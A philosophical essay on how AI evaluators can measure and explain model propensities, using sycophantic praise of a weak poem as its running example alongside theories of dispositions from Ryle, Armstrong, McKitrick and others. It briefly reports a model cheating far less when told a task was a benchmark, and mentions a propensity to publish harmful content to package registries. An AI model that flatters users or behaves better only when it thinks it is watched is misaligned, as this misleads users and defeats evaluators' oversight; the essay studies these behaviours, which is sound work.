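McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, gives a physical explanation of why a glass breaks when struck. The blow warps the glass, the strain breaks some of the silicon bonds, and these breaks start a chain reaction. The bonding is the causal basis of the glass's fragility, meaning the underlying property that, together with the blow, causes the glass to break.

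David Armstrong held that the glass's fragility is its bonding. On his view, "fragility" means whatever property makes things break when struck. In this glass that property is the bonding, so the bonding is the fragility. In the same way, if "the leak" means whatever is making the ceiling wet, and a cracked pipe is making it wet, then the leak is the cracked pipe. Armstrong accepted that a different property might have made things break when struck. He thought words like "fragile" are a convenient way to talk about ordinary properties such as molecular structure.

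On this view, a model's sycophancy is whatever feature of its weights makes flattery likely when a user shares a poem. The friend who said "it's sycophantic" named a real cause of the praise without knowing what that feature was, just as a mechanic can correctly blame a fault in the gearbox before opening it.

### Propensities as response curves

Voudouris and colleagues work out in most detail how evaluators could measure such a property. They define both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, which they describe as stable, intrinsic features of a system. To measure one, evaluators estimate

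$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

Here $v$ is the behaviour of interest, such as a flattering reply, and $\pi$ stands for the features of the situation that might make the behaviour more or less likely. The unobserved properties of the system that interact with those features are written as $\theta$. The whole expression is the probability of the behaviour, given that situation and that system. Evaluators keep $\theta$ fixed by testing one system, vary $\pi$, and record how the probability changes, which gives a response curve.

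A capability varies with the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum, while a propensity varies with incentives, such as whether the user seems vulnerable, whether a refusal would disappoint them, or whether anybody seems to be watching. Evaluators can use this difference to separate flattery from poor judgment when a model praises a flawed poem. To test judgment, they can make the poem's faults harder to spot without mentioning the author. To test for flattery, they can keep the poem the same and describe the author as more hopeful.

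The definition doesn't fit everything that people call a propensity. The European Commission's code of practice lists discriminatory bias as one, but a model that makes every nurse in its stories a woman isn't obviously responding to an incentive. Voudouris and colleagues concede that there may be other ways to divide up the features of a situation.

They describe four steps, which can be illustrated with the flattery test. First, the evaluators would specify which system they are measuring. Second, they would form a hypothesis about what causes the behaviour, such as how much the user has at stake. Third, they would rate each message for that feature before anybody runs the model, perhaps by having people score the stakes from 0 (the user found the poem online) to 4 (the user wrote it for a dying parent). Rating the messages by how often the model flattered in reply would make the argument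 circular. Finally, they would vary the stakes, keep everything else the same, sample many outputs at each level and fit a curve.

Suppose they do this for two hypothetical models, with equal numbers of prompts at each level:

| Stakes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Model D | 2% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 80% | 30% |

Both models score 30%. But if most real users had little at stake, Model C would still flatter 30% of them, while Model D would flatter fewer than 5%. The friend could also give a much better answer. Suppose Model D wrote the reply, and the message would have rated a 1 without the dying parent. Then mentioning the parent raised the chance of flattery from 5% to 80%.

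An evaluator who uses response curves also doesn't have to decide whether a model still has a propensity when something masks it, or stops it from showing. When peralice added a line saying that a task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask the object's own disposition, and so about whether a model like this keeps its full propensity to cheat when the line is present. The evaluator can treat the line as one more feature in $\pi$ and report the cheating rates with and without it.

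Voudouris and colleagues hope to use curves to predict how an AI model would behave in situations that nobody can safely test. Engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling every sample apart, and evaluators might likewise test harmless tasks that share the relevant features with dangerous ones. Voudouris and colleagues admit that finding those features is the hard part. Researchers have begun fitting statistical models of this kind to propensities, and only testing can show whether the results carry over to new tasks.

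### Averages, attacks and fitted scales

Somebody who builds a thermometer picks one property that changes with heat, such as the volume of a liquid, and calibrates a scale against it, instead of counting makeshift indicators as in the tea example from Voudouris and colleagues. The scale gives them a basis for extrapolating to temperatures they haven't tried. Early instrument makers had mistaken theories of heat, but they stated their assumptions, so others could correct them. AI evaluation is at about that stage, since nobody yet knows which cues most strongly elicit deception.

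The paper's example of a propensity shows that this work is at an early stage. The example is at first honesty under pressure, but the behaviour to be counted is giving "disallowed procedural advice", which a perfectly honest model could do.

Voudouris and colleagues object that averages mix together every reason a model might fail. They also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that nearly half tried to measure something with a contested or missing definition and fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support comparisons. Red-teaming, in which people or other models write prompts to provoke bad behaviour, has the opposite problem, because it finds worst cases. A success shows that the model can be provoked, but not whether it behaves that way readily or only under contrived pressure. In some tests, people use a model to attempt something dangerous, such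 as hacking a computer system, and the outcome may depend more on the people than on the model.

Item response theory looks more promising, because it at least gives each question its own difficulty. In its simplest form, the probability that system $j$ succeeds on item $i$ is

$$p(v_{ij}=1 \mid \theta_j, b_i) = \frac{e^{\theta_j - b_i}}{1 + e^{\theta_j - b_i}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the system's ability and $b_i$ the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance of success is 50%, and if the ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. For flattery, "ability" would mean readiness to flatter, and a "difficult" prompt would be one that rarely draws flattery.

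Because ability and difficulty are both estimated only from the results, two items can have the same difficulty for unrelated reasons, and nobody can use the difficulty number to write a new item that is equally hard. Voudouris and colleagues add that a system's measured ability shifts when other systems join or leave the comparison, although its real ability doesn't. This seems a little overstated, because only the difference between ability and difficulty, $\theta_j - b_i$, enters the formula. If the formula fitted the results perfectly, adding or removing systems could move the zero point but not the gaps between systems. With a poor fit, the gaps could move too.

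They don't reject the method itself. Psychologists who study working memory ask people to remember a list while dealing with distracting items. A theory of memory predicts that people will find this harder if the distractors are the list items in a different order than if they are in the same order. The prediction about difficulty comes from the theory, and the statistics only make it more precise.

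### Explaining without looking inside

Voudouris and colleagues conclude that evaluators can explain and predict a model's behaviour from its dispositions without an account of the underlying mechanism. Similarly, a tester can find the force at which a glass breaks without knowing anything about silicon bonds.

I think this is right about the circumstances and less clear about the model.

Striking the same glass with different forces can show that force matters, but showing that something in the glass matters requires changing the glass, for instance by striking a toughened one just as hard. Likewise, a response curve for one model is evidence that high stakes cause flattery. Evidence that a property of the model causes flattery has to come from other models or, better, from the same model after a change to its weights. Comparing it with another developer's model also brings back Borsboom's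 worry that a difference between two systems needn't correspond to any single process inside either.

### The glass, the box and the bearer

Evaluators have to specify what has the propensity. Voudouris and colleagues compare a deployed AI model to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is just as fragile in the box, so a tester who drops the box and finds the glass intact has learned about the glass and box together. A hard enough shake may still break the glass, so it is worth knowing about both the glass alone and the glass in its box.

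A language model's propensity could belong to the weights, to the weights together with a system prompt, or to the whole product with its filters and tools. When Pulipaka and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra to put accuracy first, it failed their sycophancy test far less often. If the propensity belongs to the weights, it stayed the same and the instruction changed only the circumstances, but if it belongs to the weights and prompt together, there were two systems with different propensities. Voudouris and colleagues think no choice is correct in every case, and ask only that evaluators state theirs.

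Whether "the model" means the product or the weights affects explanations as well as labels. Suppose a company's system prompt calls for warmth, and the same weights rarely flatter users without it. Calling the product sycophantic is then true and may explain its praise, but calling the weights sycophantic is misleading because it leaves out the instruction that made the difference.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, do specify what has the property. They identify a language model with the function that its parameters and architecture compute, which takes in tokens and gives a score for each possible next token. They treat everything else, including the temperature, the prompt and any content filter, as background conditions, because evaluators vary these things from test to test. On their view, a feature belongs to the model only to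 the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all tests.

Under that convention, a model that gives a flattering one-word verdict 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, and never at zero, is the same model with the same dispositions at both settings. If a perfect content filter masked a harmful ability, the model would still have the general ability, but the filtered system would not.

A product's dispositions can therefore depend on things outside the weights. McKitrick argues that some dispositions are extrinsic in this way. For example, a town stops being vulnerable when somebody builds a fortress around it, even though the town itself hasn't changed. Voudouris and colleagues call dispositions intrinsic, but there they cite, among other works, McKitrick's later paper "A case for extrinsic dispositions". They could reply that the fortress is part of the system under test, but then the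 disposition belongs to the town and fortress together rather than to the town alone.

### Trying and succeeding

Harding and Sharadin are mainly interested in capabilities. On their analysis, a model can do something if it reliably succeeds when it tries, under some set of background conditions. "Trying" here means only that the goal is the best explanation of the output. They test for this by changing the input. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces "+". A model that answers "57" because the user told it to give that answer to every question would fail, since its answer wouldn't change with the numbers.

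They use this to describe training on human feedback, which they think mostly leaves a model's abilities unchanged and changes how often it tries to use them. In a footnote, they suggest that evaluators who care about what a model will do should report its "propensity to try". A response curve would suit this well because it could show how the rate of trying changes with incentives.

The same test could help with the poem. If the model praised the poem to please its author, the praise should stop when the user says a rival wrote it, but continue when the user's poem is replaced with a worse one of their own. Praise that continues after the change of author looks more like poor judgment. An evaluator would have to compare rates of praise over many samples. Harding and Sharadin also accept that behavioural evidence alone can't settle which goal best explains an output, and they leave open whether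 explanations by goals reduce to causal explanations.

### The argument that dispositions do nothing

Voudouris and colleagues write that any serious account of dispositions is committed to three claims, namely that dispositions have a causal basis, that they come in degrees, and that systems can be compared with respect to them. They support all three with a single citation to *Three theses about dispositions* (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, 1982), which defends a different set of claims, that dispositions have causal bases, are distinct from those bases, and are causally impotent.

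Only the causal basis is on both lists. Degrees and comparisons are closer to Manley and Wasserman's work, and comparisons are harder to make than the list suggests. Model C flatters more than Model D when the stakes are low but less when they are high, so we can't say which is more sycophantic until we decide how much weight to give each level of stakes.

The missing theses matter more, because they cast doubt on the claim that a propensity causes anything. Prior and colleagues first argue that a disposition must have a basis. In a deterministic world, if a knock will break a glass, some properties of the glass and the knock are together sufficient for the breaking, and those properties include the basis. They extend the thesis to chance dispositions, where the basis and the trigger are sufficient for the *probability* of the manifestation. This fits language models, whose weights, prompt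 and temperature fix the probability of "superb" before the software makes a random draw.

They give two arguments that a disposition is distinct from its basis. The first is that some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules. If fragility were identical with each of these bases, the bases would be identical with each other, and they aren't. The second argument draws on Saul Kripke's work on names. If each of two names picks out the same thing in every possible situation, then "the first is the second", if true, could not have been false. Fragility could have had a different basis, so it isn't identical with its actual one.

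Among the glass's own properties, the basis is enough to explain the breaking, so "there is nothing left for any other properties of the object to do". Fragility is one of those other properties, so it is causally impotent.

In a language model, no step in computing the probabilities or drawing a token takes the model's sycophancy as an input. A list of every step that led to "superb" would be a complete causal account, and it wouldn't include sycophancy.

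The force of the impotence argument against Voudouris and colleagues depends on what they think a propensity is. In some places they treat it as the function from situations to probabilities, and a function doesn't cause a token to appear. In others they treat it as an underlying property of the system, and they allow that $\theta$ could be a set of specific capabilities. If the propensity is $\theta$, it can be a cause, but they then need Armstrong's identification or some other answer to the impotence argument, and they don't give one. Their advice about measurement holds either way, because an evaluator can draw a good response curve without knowing whether the propensity causes anything.

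### The identity theorist's reply

Armstrong's followers can reject the middle step of the impotence argument. If fragility is identical to the bonding, the two aren't competing causes, and fragility causes whatever the bonding causes.

They still have to account for the fact that different fragile things have different bases. Stephen Mumford's answer is that each instance of fragility is identical with an instance of some basis, though fragility in general isn't identical with any one basis. One model's sycophancy would then be a certain feature of its weights, and another model's would be a different feature. Elizabeth Prior objected that it is unclear what an "instance" is if an instance of one property can also be an instance of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument from names seems to threaten Mumford's version too.

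The reverse problem, in which several dispositions share one basis, may be worse for AI models. According to McKitrick, electrical and thermal conductivity have the same basis in metals. If each were identical with that basis, they would be one property. But they seem to have different effects. In an example from Ned Block, a metal rod whose two conductivities always rise together heats up and sets off a bomb. Intuitively, the rise in thermal conductivity helped cause the explosion, but the rise in electrical conductivity didn't.

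All of a language model's propensities have a basis in the same weights. If the basis of each were the weights as a whole, the model's sycophancy would be identical with its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and naming either one would not explain any particular behavior. The identity theorist needs a narrower feature of the weights that produces flattery and not everything else the model does. Interpretability researchers look for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits, but the philosophy doesn't guarantee that each propensity has one.

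### McKitrick's defence of dispositions as causes

McKitrick instead treats the disposition and its basis as distinct. She separates two things people might mean by calling a property causally relevant. They might mean that it is worth mentioning in a causal explanation, which depends partly on what the audience already knows. For example, if Johnny owns a white baseball and a yellow foam ball, someone may explain a broken window by saying that he threw the white one, though its whiteness did nothing to break the window. Or they might mean that the property makes a difference to what happens, regardless of who wants the explanation. She calls this causal efficacy and argues that dispositions can have it.

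McKitrick first argues that how someone describes a cause doesn't affect whether it is one. This answers the complaint behind the joke about opium's "dormitive virtue". Fragility is by definition connected with breaking, so "it broke because it was fragile" can seem true by definition and therefore not to report a cause. McKitrick points out that "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is also true by definition, and the fire still had a cause. Similarly, sunburn is by definition a result of the sun, and the sun does burn people.

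A simple test of whether a property caused an effect is to ask whether the effect would have happened without it. Fragility passes, since the glass wouldn't have broken if it hadn't been fragile. But the test is too easy to pass, because electrical conductivity also passes in Block's example. Similarly, if a round of training made a model both less flattering and less talkative, its talkativeness might pass as a cause of its earlier praise.

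McKitrick prefers a stricter condition. An efficacious property must belong to a set of properties that is sufficient for the effect, given the laws of nature, and every member of the set must be needed for that sufficiency. Where chance is involved, the set need only fix the effect's probability. She grants that this isn't yet a full definition and that it needs more restrictions on which properties the set may include. But the condition allows an effect to have more than one such set. The bonding and the blow form one, and the fragility and the blow may form another.

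She therefore rejects the main premise of the impotence argument, that once some properties are sufficient for an effect, no others help cause it. Jonathan Schaffer later defended a similar point with the example of a rock that breaks a window. Either half of the rock would have been enough to break the window, but both halves helped, so a sufficient cause need not be the only cause. The comparison with a model is imperfect, because somebody could throw the halves separately, whereas nobody can remove a model's weights and leave its sycophancy behind.

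McKitrick's *Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?* (2005) compares several proposed criteria for causal relevance, including explanatory power, counterfactual dependence and minimal sufficiency. She concludes that dispositions are causally relevant on the accounts with the best independent support. Someone who favours a stricter account, on which only the most basic properties cause anything, can still disagree.

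The two sides disagree less about explanation than about causation. Frank Jackson, who made the impotence argument with two co-authors, agreed that it is informative to say that a glass broke because it was fragile. It tells the listener that the glass broke because of its own nature and not, for example, because of something peculiar about the blow. He and Philip Pettit developed this idea into an account of "program explanation", on which a property can explain an event without causing it.

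## The view that a disposition explains without being a further cause

Prior and colleagues would say that a model's sycophancy causes nothing, because it isn't one of the steps that lead to a flattering word. Gilbert Ryle would have said that anyone who expected to find it among those steps had misunderstood what kind of word "sycophancy" is. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The word "university" refers to how everything the visitor has already seen fits together, not to another building.

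### Two answers about a broken glass

Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* distinguishes two kinds of answer to the question of why a glass broke. "A stone hit it" reports the event that caused the breaking. "It was brittle" means, roughly, that if anything struck or twisted the glass sharply, the glass would fly into pieces rather than stretch or dissolve. This second answer states a rule and doesn't report another event. It explains the breaking as an instance of the rule, since something struck the glass and it flew into pieces. Ryle called such rules "inference tickets" because anyone who has one can predict and explain what the object does, and sometimes prevent it.

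Ryle took "he boasted from vanity" to mean that a man boasted to a stranger and that this fits a general truth about him, namely that he does whatever he thinks will win admiration and envy whenever he sees a chance. Other philosophers supposed that a pang of vanity had come first and caused the boast. Ryle replied that nobody could check this, because even if the man reported a pang, any of a thousand other things happening at that moment might have been the cause. He added that a student who loves symbolic logic doesn't feel a twinge of interest before every page. If the twinges came every twenty minutes, the student would still be working from interest in between.

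The point about checking doesn't carry over well to AI models, since researchers can suppress part of a model's internal activity and see whether the output changes. The point about the twinges carries over better, since a model could be thoroughly sycophantic without any burst of activity that comes before every flattering word and at no other time.

A friend who followed Ryle could give the disappointed poet two compatible explanations of the model's flattery. The first is the trigger, a message containing a weak poem and a remark about a dying parent. The second is the rule that this model tends to overpraise work when its author has a lot at stake. Ryle admitted that brittleness doesn't explain why a glass broke at 10 p.m. in particular, and that for this we need the stone. The poet's message explains less than the stone does, because the same message might draw honest criticism six times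 in ten. From the rule, the friend can infer only that flattery was fairly likely.

Donald Davidson, who argued that people's reasons cause their actions, pointed out that causal explanations often cite standing conditions, as when we say a plate broke because it had a crack. Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, finds Davidson and Ryle closer than they seem. Both thought that some event triggers the breaking and explains why it happened when it did. They disagreed about dispositions. Davidson thought they were states that can be part of a causal explanation, whereas Ryle thought that having a disposition is only being liable to get into a state, not being in one.

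David Armstrong complained that Ryle had left out the underlying structure that makes the glass break. Alvarez answers that every brittle thing may have such a structure even if having one isn't part of what "brittle" means. That seems right about the word, but then calling something brittle explains rather little. Nobody doubts that a language model has an underlying structure, so it would be useful if calling a model "sycophantic" described something about that structure.

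### Several routes to the same praise

According to Owens's summary in *A Defence of Dispositionalism* (2014), Jackson and Pettit held that fragility doesn't itself break the glass, but that its presence "programmes for" the presence of some structure that does. This fits an account of dispositions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Prior and Jackson, on which fragility is the property of having some property or other that leads to breaking. On Jackson and Pettit's view, someone who learns that the glass was fragile learns that it had some structure that leads to breaking, though not which one.

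Suppose a model has three internal routes to praising a weak poem. One responds to signs of grief. Another goes along with whatever the author seems to think of the work. The third opens all feedback with a compliment, which the rest of the reply then has to match. Suppose also that the poet's message contains the cues for all three, that each route operates half the time, independently of the others, and that any one of them is enough for flattery. The chance of flattery is then

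$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^3 = 87.5\%$$

If only the grief route operated this time, the model did praise the poem because the poet mentioned a dying parent. But a poet who left the parent out next time would still face a 75% chance of flattery from the other two routes. The explanation "It praised the poem because it is sycophantic" is vaguer but more useful to the poet, who would do better to ask somebody else than to keep rewording the message.

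With a different model, the advice could be worse. If the grief route were the only one, leaving out the parent would stop the flattery, and calling the model sycophantic would omit the one fact the poet could use. So whether the general or the specific explanation is better depends on how many routes there are, which a propensity score doesn't measure.

How much "sycophantic" explains also depends on which routes to overpraise it covers. There might be a fourth, in which the model does not detect that the poem is weak. If "sycophantic" covers that too, it means only "likely to overpraise, for whatever reason", and calling the model sycophantic adds little to reporting its score.

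### What it would take to change a propensity

According to James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation, one thing explains another, roughly, if changing the first would change the second. Whatever makes the change must affect the second thing only through the first.

In *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, Taylor suggests that an interventionist might accept the explanation that a woman called Laura fell asleep because she took opium, which has a dormitive virtue, since the opium made the difference. But the obvious experiment, giving Laura a sugar pill instead, changes everything about what she swallowed, so it shows that the opium mattered without showing which of its properties did. Sending the poem to a blunter model has the same limitation.

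To test whether sycophancy itself causes the flattery, a researcher would have to change the sycophancy and leave the rest of the model alone, and there is no obvious way to do that. Retraining changes many things at once. A system prompt can reduce the flattery, but arguably it changes only the circumstances. The researcher could try steering, which changes the model's internal activations along a chosen direction. If steering stopped the flattery, the researcher could naturally conclude that whatever the direction represents was a cause, but would still have to argue that it should be called sycophancy.

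There is also a risk that the test can't fail. If a model's propensity to flatter *this* poet is just its probability of flattering this poet, any change in one is by definition a change in the other, and no experiment is needed to show it.

A fairer test would define the propensity by what the model does elsewhere. A developer could retrain a model on business plans until it stopped flattering the people who wrote them, then test it on poems. If it also flattered poets less, that would suggest that something common to both situations had contributed to the flattery, though the developer would need to check that retraining hadn't made the model harsher about everything. If it flattered poets as much as before, "sycophantic" had covered at least two separate tendencies, and the one measured on business plans did not explain the praise for the poem.

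### Molière's doctor

The joke about the dormitive virtue comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which the performers act out a medical student's examination. The doctors ask why opium makes people sleep. The student, who is really the hypochondriac of the title, answers that it contains a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. They applaud and admit him to the profession.

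Taylor sorts the complaints about the student's answer into four groups. The first is that the answer is circular if the dormitive virtue is just opium's regular effect on people. The second is that the virtue is a mystery if it is something more, because the student hasn't said what it is. The third is that the answer leaves out the causal detail. The fourth is that this detail fully accounts for the sleep and leaves nothing for the virtue to cause, which is the impotence argument again.

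The last complaint is that a dormitive virtue is too specific to explain much, even if some more general powers can. The seventeenth-century philosopher Nicolas Malebranche made a related criticism of people who gave fire a separate faculty for each of its effects, such as drying, hardening and softening. Evaluators could easily make the same mistake. It makes sense to measure a model's propensity to publish harmful content to package registries, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.2. But if the model did publish such content, citing that propensity to explain why would be too specific to explain much, like the student's answer.

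The answer still has some content, because it locates the cause in the opium rather than in the patients or the room. Owens reports a similar defence by Stephen Mumford, who held that the answer rules out coincidence and divine intervention. Mumford thought it sounds trivial because we already assume that opium makes people sleep. The examiners assumed this when they asked their question, so the student told them only what they already knew.

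This helps with the poem, because the poet's question assumed much less. Taylor says critics mostly attack the general claim that opium reliably brings on sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. They object less to the claim about Laura, or to the claim that Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because only Laura had taken opium. "This model flatters people so often because it is sycophantic" is like the general claim and about as bad. "It flattered the poet because it is sycophantic" is like the claim about Laura. The friend's answer counts against two other explanations the poet might reasonably have considered, that the poem was good after all and the magazine was wrong, or that something in the request had demanded praise.

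The friend is justified in giving that answer only if the evaluators ruled out poor judgment by the model. Otherwise, the friend can say only that the praise came from a model that overpraises.

Taylor proposes that a good explanation must report that one thing really depends on another, and that the dependence must be of a kind that suits the occasion. Doctors usually want a mechanism, such as the one McKitrick gives for opium, in which alkaloids like morphine bind to receptors in the brain. Metaphysicians are often content with powers. So people may disagree about the student's answer because they have different occasions in mind. Taylor compares a scene in the television comedy *Police Squad*, in which a detective asks where a rock thrown through a window came from, and a forensic scientist starts to describe the cooling of the Earth.

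By this standard, "because it is sycophantic" may be enough explanation for a poet deciding whether to trust the model's opinion of the next poem, but not for a developer who wants to fix the model. Similarly, "because it is reckless" would be a poor root cause analysis in a report to the European Commission after a serious incident.

This doesn't settle the dispute with those who think a propensity is only a summary, nor does Taylor claim it does. If a dormitive virtue just is the pattern of people falling asleep, the pattern doesn't depend on it, and the explanation fails on every occasion. Ryle can say that his rules go beyond any pattern of events because they also cover cases that never arise, such as prompts that nobody sends. But he would still need to explain how a particular reply depends on a rule. Taylor accepts several kinds of dependence besides causation, including dependence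 between concepts, so one of them may fit. Ryle doesn't say which when he talks of bringing an event under a rule.

### Finding the pattern

Owens, who defends a view much like Ryle's, thinks Ryle conceded too much when he denied that dispositional explanations are causal. Suppose a dog barks, a light flickers and Bob presses a button on his remote control at the same moment, and then a picture appears on his television. We know that pressing the button caused the picture because we know that televisions are disposed to respond to remote controls, not to barking or flickering lights. We need to know about the disposition to tell which event was the cause, but the disposition isn't an additional cause.

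The poet's message also mixed several things: a dying parent, perhaps a spelling mistake, and a question at the end. If the model's response curve rises with the stakes and stays flat for spelling, the friend can infer that the mention of the parent was probably what mattered. Helping evaluators identify which part of a message mattered may be this view's most useful contribution.

Not every pattern explains, as an example from Owens shows. In a flat shared by a deaf man and his blind brother, the doorbell button makes a lamp flash and a bell ring. Whenever the lamp flashes, the blind brother's eardrums vibrate, but the lamp doesn't explain the vibration. We can check this by removing the bulb or muffling the bell. An evaluation would have the same problem if every high-stakes message in its prompts were also long. The scores would rise with both length and stakes, and the evaluators would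 need some short, high-stakes messages to tell which one mattered.

Owens agrees with Ryle that a disposition is not an internal state, and uses sugar to argue for this. Sugar's solubility in water is the same thing as water's ability to dissolve sugar. A feature of the sugar and a feature of the water play different parts in dissolving, and both are needed, so solubility can't be identical with the sugar's feature alone. Similarly, whether a model overpraises poems depends partly on the poems. An identity theorist could reply that we normally take the water for granted when we talk about sugar, and that evaluators hold the poems fixed when they compare models. Owens considers this reply a sleight of hand, but it seems fairly harmless when evaluators compare two models on the same prompts.

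He also borrows a comparison from Lynne Rudder Baker. A savings bank's good financial health can explain things, although it isn't located in any one of the bank's offices. It depends on many facts, some of them outside the bank, such as the condition of its borrowers' houses.

Eric Schwitzgebel, whose account of belief was a starting point for Owens, argues that looking for one precise inner cause can be a mistake even when an explanation is plainly correct. Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch because she believes there is beer in the fridge. She also believes, among other things, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, that there are at least three bottles, and that they are probably in the door. If her belief can vary in nine respects, with ten possibilities for each, it has $10^9$ versions. Anyone who thinks beliefs are separate items stored in the head has to say exactly which version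 got her off the couch. Schwitzgebel thinks this is a bad question, much like asking for the single sentence that states the cause of the First World War. Some mechanism moved Cynthia, but "she believes there's beer in the fridge" describes the overall pattern of her dispositions, and several descriptions of that pattern can be equally good.

We could ask the same bad question about the poem. Perhaps the model praised it because the poet was grieving, or because the poet hoped to hear something kind, or because criticism would have hurt. There may be no fact about which of these was the exact reason, and the friend's explanation doesn't depend on there being one. Still, Schwitzgebel's argument relies partly on how absurd it would be to correct someone's account of Cynthia with a "brain-o-scope", and researchers do have imperfect instruments for looking inside language models. If they found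 that one narrow feature of the computation produced the flattery, it would be odd to insist on the vaguer description.

### The right output for the wrong reason

All these explanations face a serious difficulty. Suppose a sycophantic model calls a weak poem superb, but only because it failed to notice the faults, so it would have said the same whoever had written it. The case fits Ryle's rule, because the model tends to overpraise in such circumstances and did so here, but the model's sycophancy is not why it praised this poem.

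The opposite mistake is to explain a single act by a general trait that the person lacks. Elizabeth Anscombe objected to Ryle that a man may boast from vanity once in his life without being a vain man. Alvarez agrees and distinguishes joining a tennis club out of ambition from joining it because one is an ambitious person. Likewise, a generally blunt model might flatter a single user. Explaining that reply by the model's general character would be wrong, even though the reply was real flattery.

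Ryle knew that performances that look the same can differ. A parrot may repeat a joke without having a sense of humour, and a clown trips just as a clumsy person does. But the clown trips on purpose, after long rehearsal, at the best moment, where the children can see and without getting hurt. Ryle denied that the difference lay in some extra event inside the clown's head. In *The Concept of Mind*, he recommends finding out how people have behaved on other occasions when it is unclear why they did something, such as leaving a well-paid job for a humble government post in wartime. Someone who is indifferent to money and would give up anything to help win the war probably acted from patriotism, while someone who is timid and hates regimentation may have wanted to avoid military service.

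Evaluators can do better than this by repeating the occasion with one thing changed. They could send the same poem again and say that a rival wrote it, as Harding and Sharadin's test suggests. Suppose the model praises the poem in 40% of replies when the user claims to have written it and in 10% when the user credits a rival. That is good evidence that most of the praise for the user was flattery. But if the model misjudges the poem equally often whoever is said to have written it, about ten of every 100 replies to the user contain praise that anyone would have got. Those ten may read exactly like the thirty that are flattery, so evaluators may be unable to tell which kind the poet received.

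According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis excluded such cases by holding that breaking manifests fragility only if it comes about through a certain direct and standard process, so a styrofoam dish that somebody tears apart doesn't count. We could likewise say that praise manifests sycophancy only if it comes about in the standard way for flattery. This seems to me the right answer, but it is a serious problem for Ryle, because it makes the truth of the explanation depend on what happened inside the model. Jackson and Pettit can accept it more easily because they always held that there was an underlying cause. They can say that the explanation is true if the praise came about through one of the processes that "sycophantic" covers, and false if the model simply misjudged the poem.

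Finding out which route operated may require looking inside the model or trying to restart it partway through the reply. The difference may not matter to the poet, since the praise was worthless either way, but it should matter to the developer, because training the model to stop pleasing authors could remove the thirty flattering replies and leave the other ten unchanged.

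## Whether a probability can explain a single output

Even a researcher who had identified every mechanism that produces flattery in a model could usually give only the probability of a flattering reply, because the software draws each token at random. Suppose another poet sends the model a weak poem, adds that she thinks it is her best work, and gets a flattering reply. Evaluators then resend her exact message thousands of times and find that 60% of the replies are flattering, compared with 20% when they delete the sentence with her opinion.

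The 60% is specific to her message rather than an average over 200 test prompts, so she learns more from it than she would from a propensity score. But the chance was also 60% each time the model criticised the poem honestly instead, and philosophers of science disagree about whether such a probability can explain a single outcome.

### High chances, raised chances and improbable events

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern discussion begins with a model whose main advocate was Carl Hempel. He thought of an explanation as an argument that the event was to be expected. Ideally, a law of nature and the facts of the case entail that the event would happen. If the law is only statistical, they can at best make the event probable, and Hempel required that probability to be high.

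In Hempel's best-known example, a patient recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin, which cures nearly everybody. But if the patient had a resistant strain, recovery was unlikely. Hempel (1968) therefore defended a "requirement of maximal specificity", which roughly means that an explanation must place the case in the narrowest class known to affect the probability. By these standards, a 60% chance of flattery only weakly explains a flattering reply, and a 40% chance of honesty doesn't explain an honest one.

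Salmon (1971) argued that philosophers of explanation had confused how probable an event is with whether some factor changes its probability. A man who takes his wife's birth-control pills is almost certain not to become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why. Conversely, most people with untreated syphilis never develop the brain disease paresis, but only they can get it, so syphilis seems to explain the cases that occur. Salmon proposed dividing the cases by every factor that changes the probability, until no further division changes it. The explanation then consists of the probability in each group and the group the event belongs to.

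For Salmon, the poet's opinion helps to explain the flattery because it raised the chance of flattery from 20% to 60%. Her opinion would also help to explain an honest reply, even though it lowered the chance of one from 80% to 40%. Salmon accepted such cases, but it sounds odd to say that the model criticised her poem partly because she had praised it.

The philosopher D. H. Mellor replied in 1976 that raising a probability matters only because it helps make the probability high. He wrote that a smoker's cancer is not well explained while its probability is below one half. So if the poet's opinion had raised the chance of flattery from 5% to 40%, Mellor would have said the flattery was still not well explained, even though the opinion had made it eight times as likely.

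Richard Jeffrey argued in 1969 that we understand the improbable results of a random process as well as its probable ones. In both cases the explanation is that this process produced the result. Railton (1978) developed a similar idea in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, using the example of a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle. A given nucleus has about a one in six billion chance of doing so in a year, so nobody could show that the decay was to be expected. Railton instead derives the chance from physical theory, describes the mechanism responsible, and adds that the nucleus did decay.

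Jeffrey and Railton have the stronger argument, at least for sampled text. If a message has a 51% chance of getting a flattering reply, the same weights, message and software produce both the flattering replies and the honest ones, so it would be strange if only the flattering ones had an explanation. But Railton also asks for an account of the mechanism behind the probability.

None of these philosophers would be satisfied with the 30% that the first poet's friend quoted. It is too low for Hempel and Mellor. Salmon would object that it averages over messages with very different chances, and Railton would object that it isn't the chance of the reply in question.

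### Finding the chance of one reply

The model's reply to the second poet belongs to many classes, including its replies to people who share their work, to people who say they like what they have written, and to this exact message. The rate of flattery may differ between these classes. If a probability is just a frequency in some class, somebody has to decide which class gives the probability of this reply. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and insurers face it whenever they price a policy for a young, careful driver who lives on a dangerous road.

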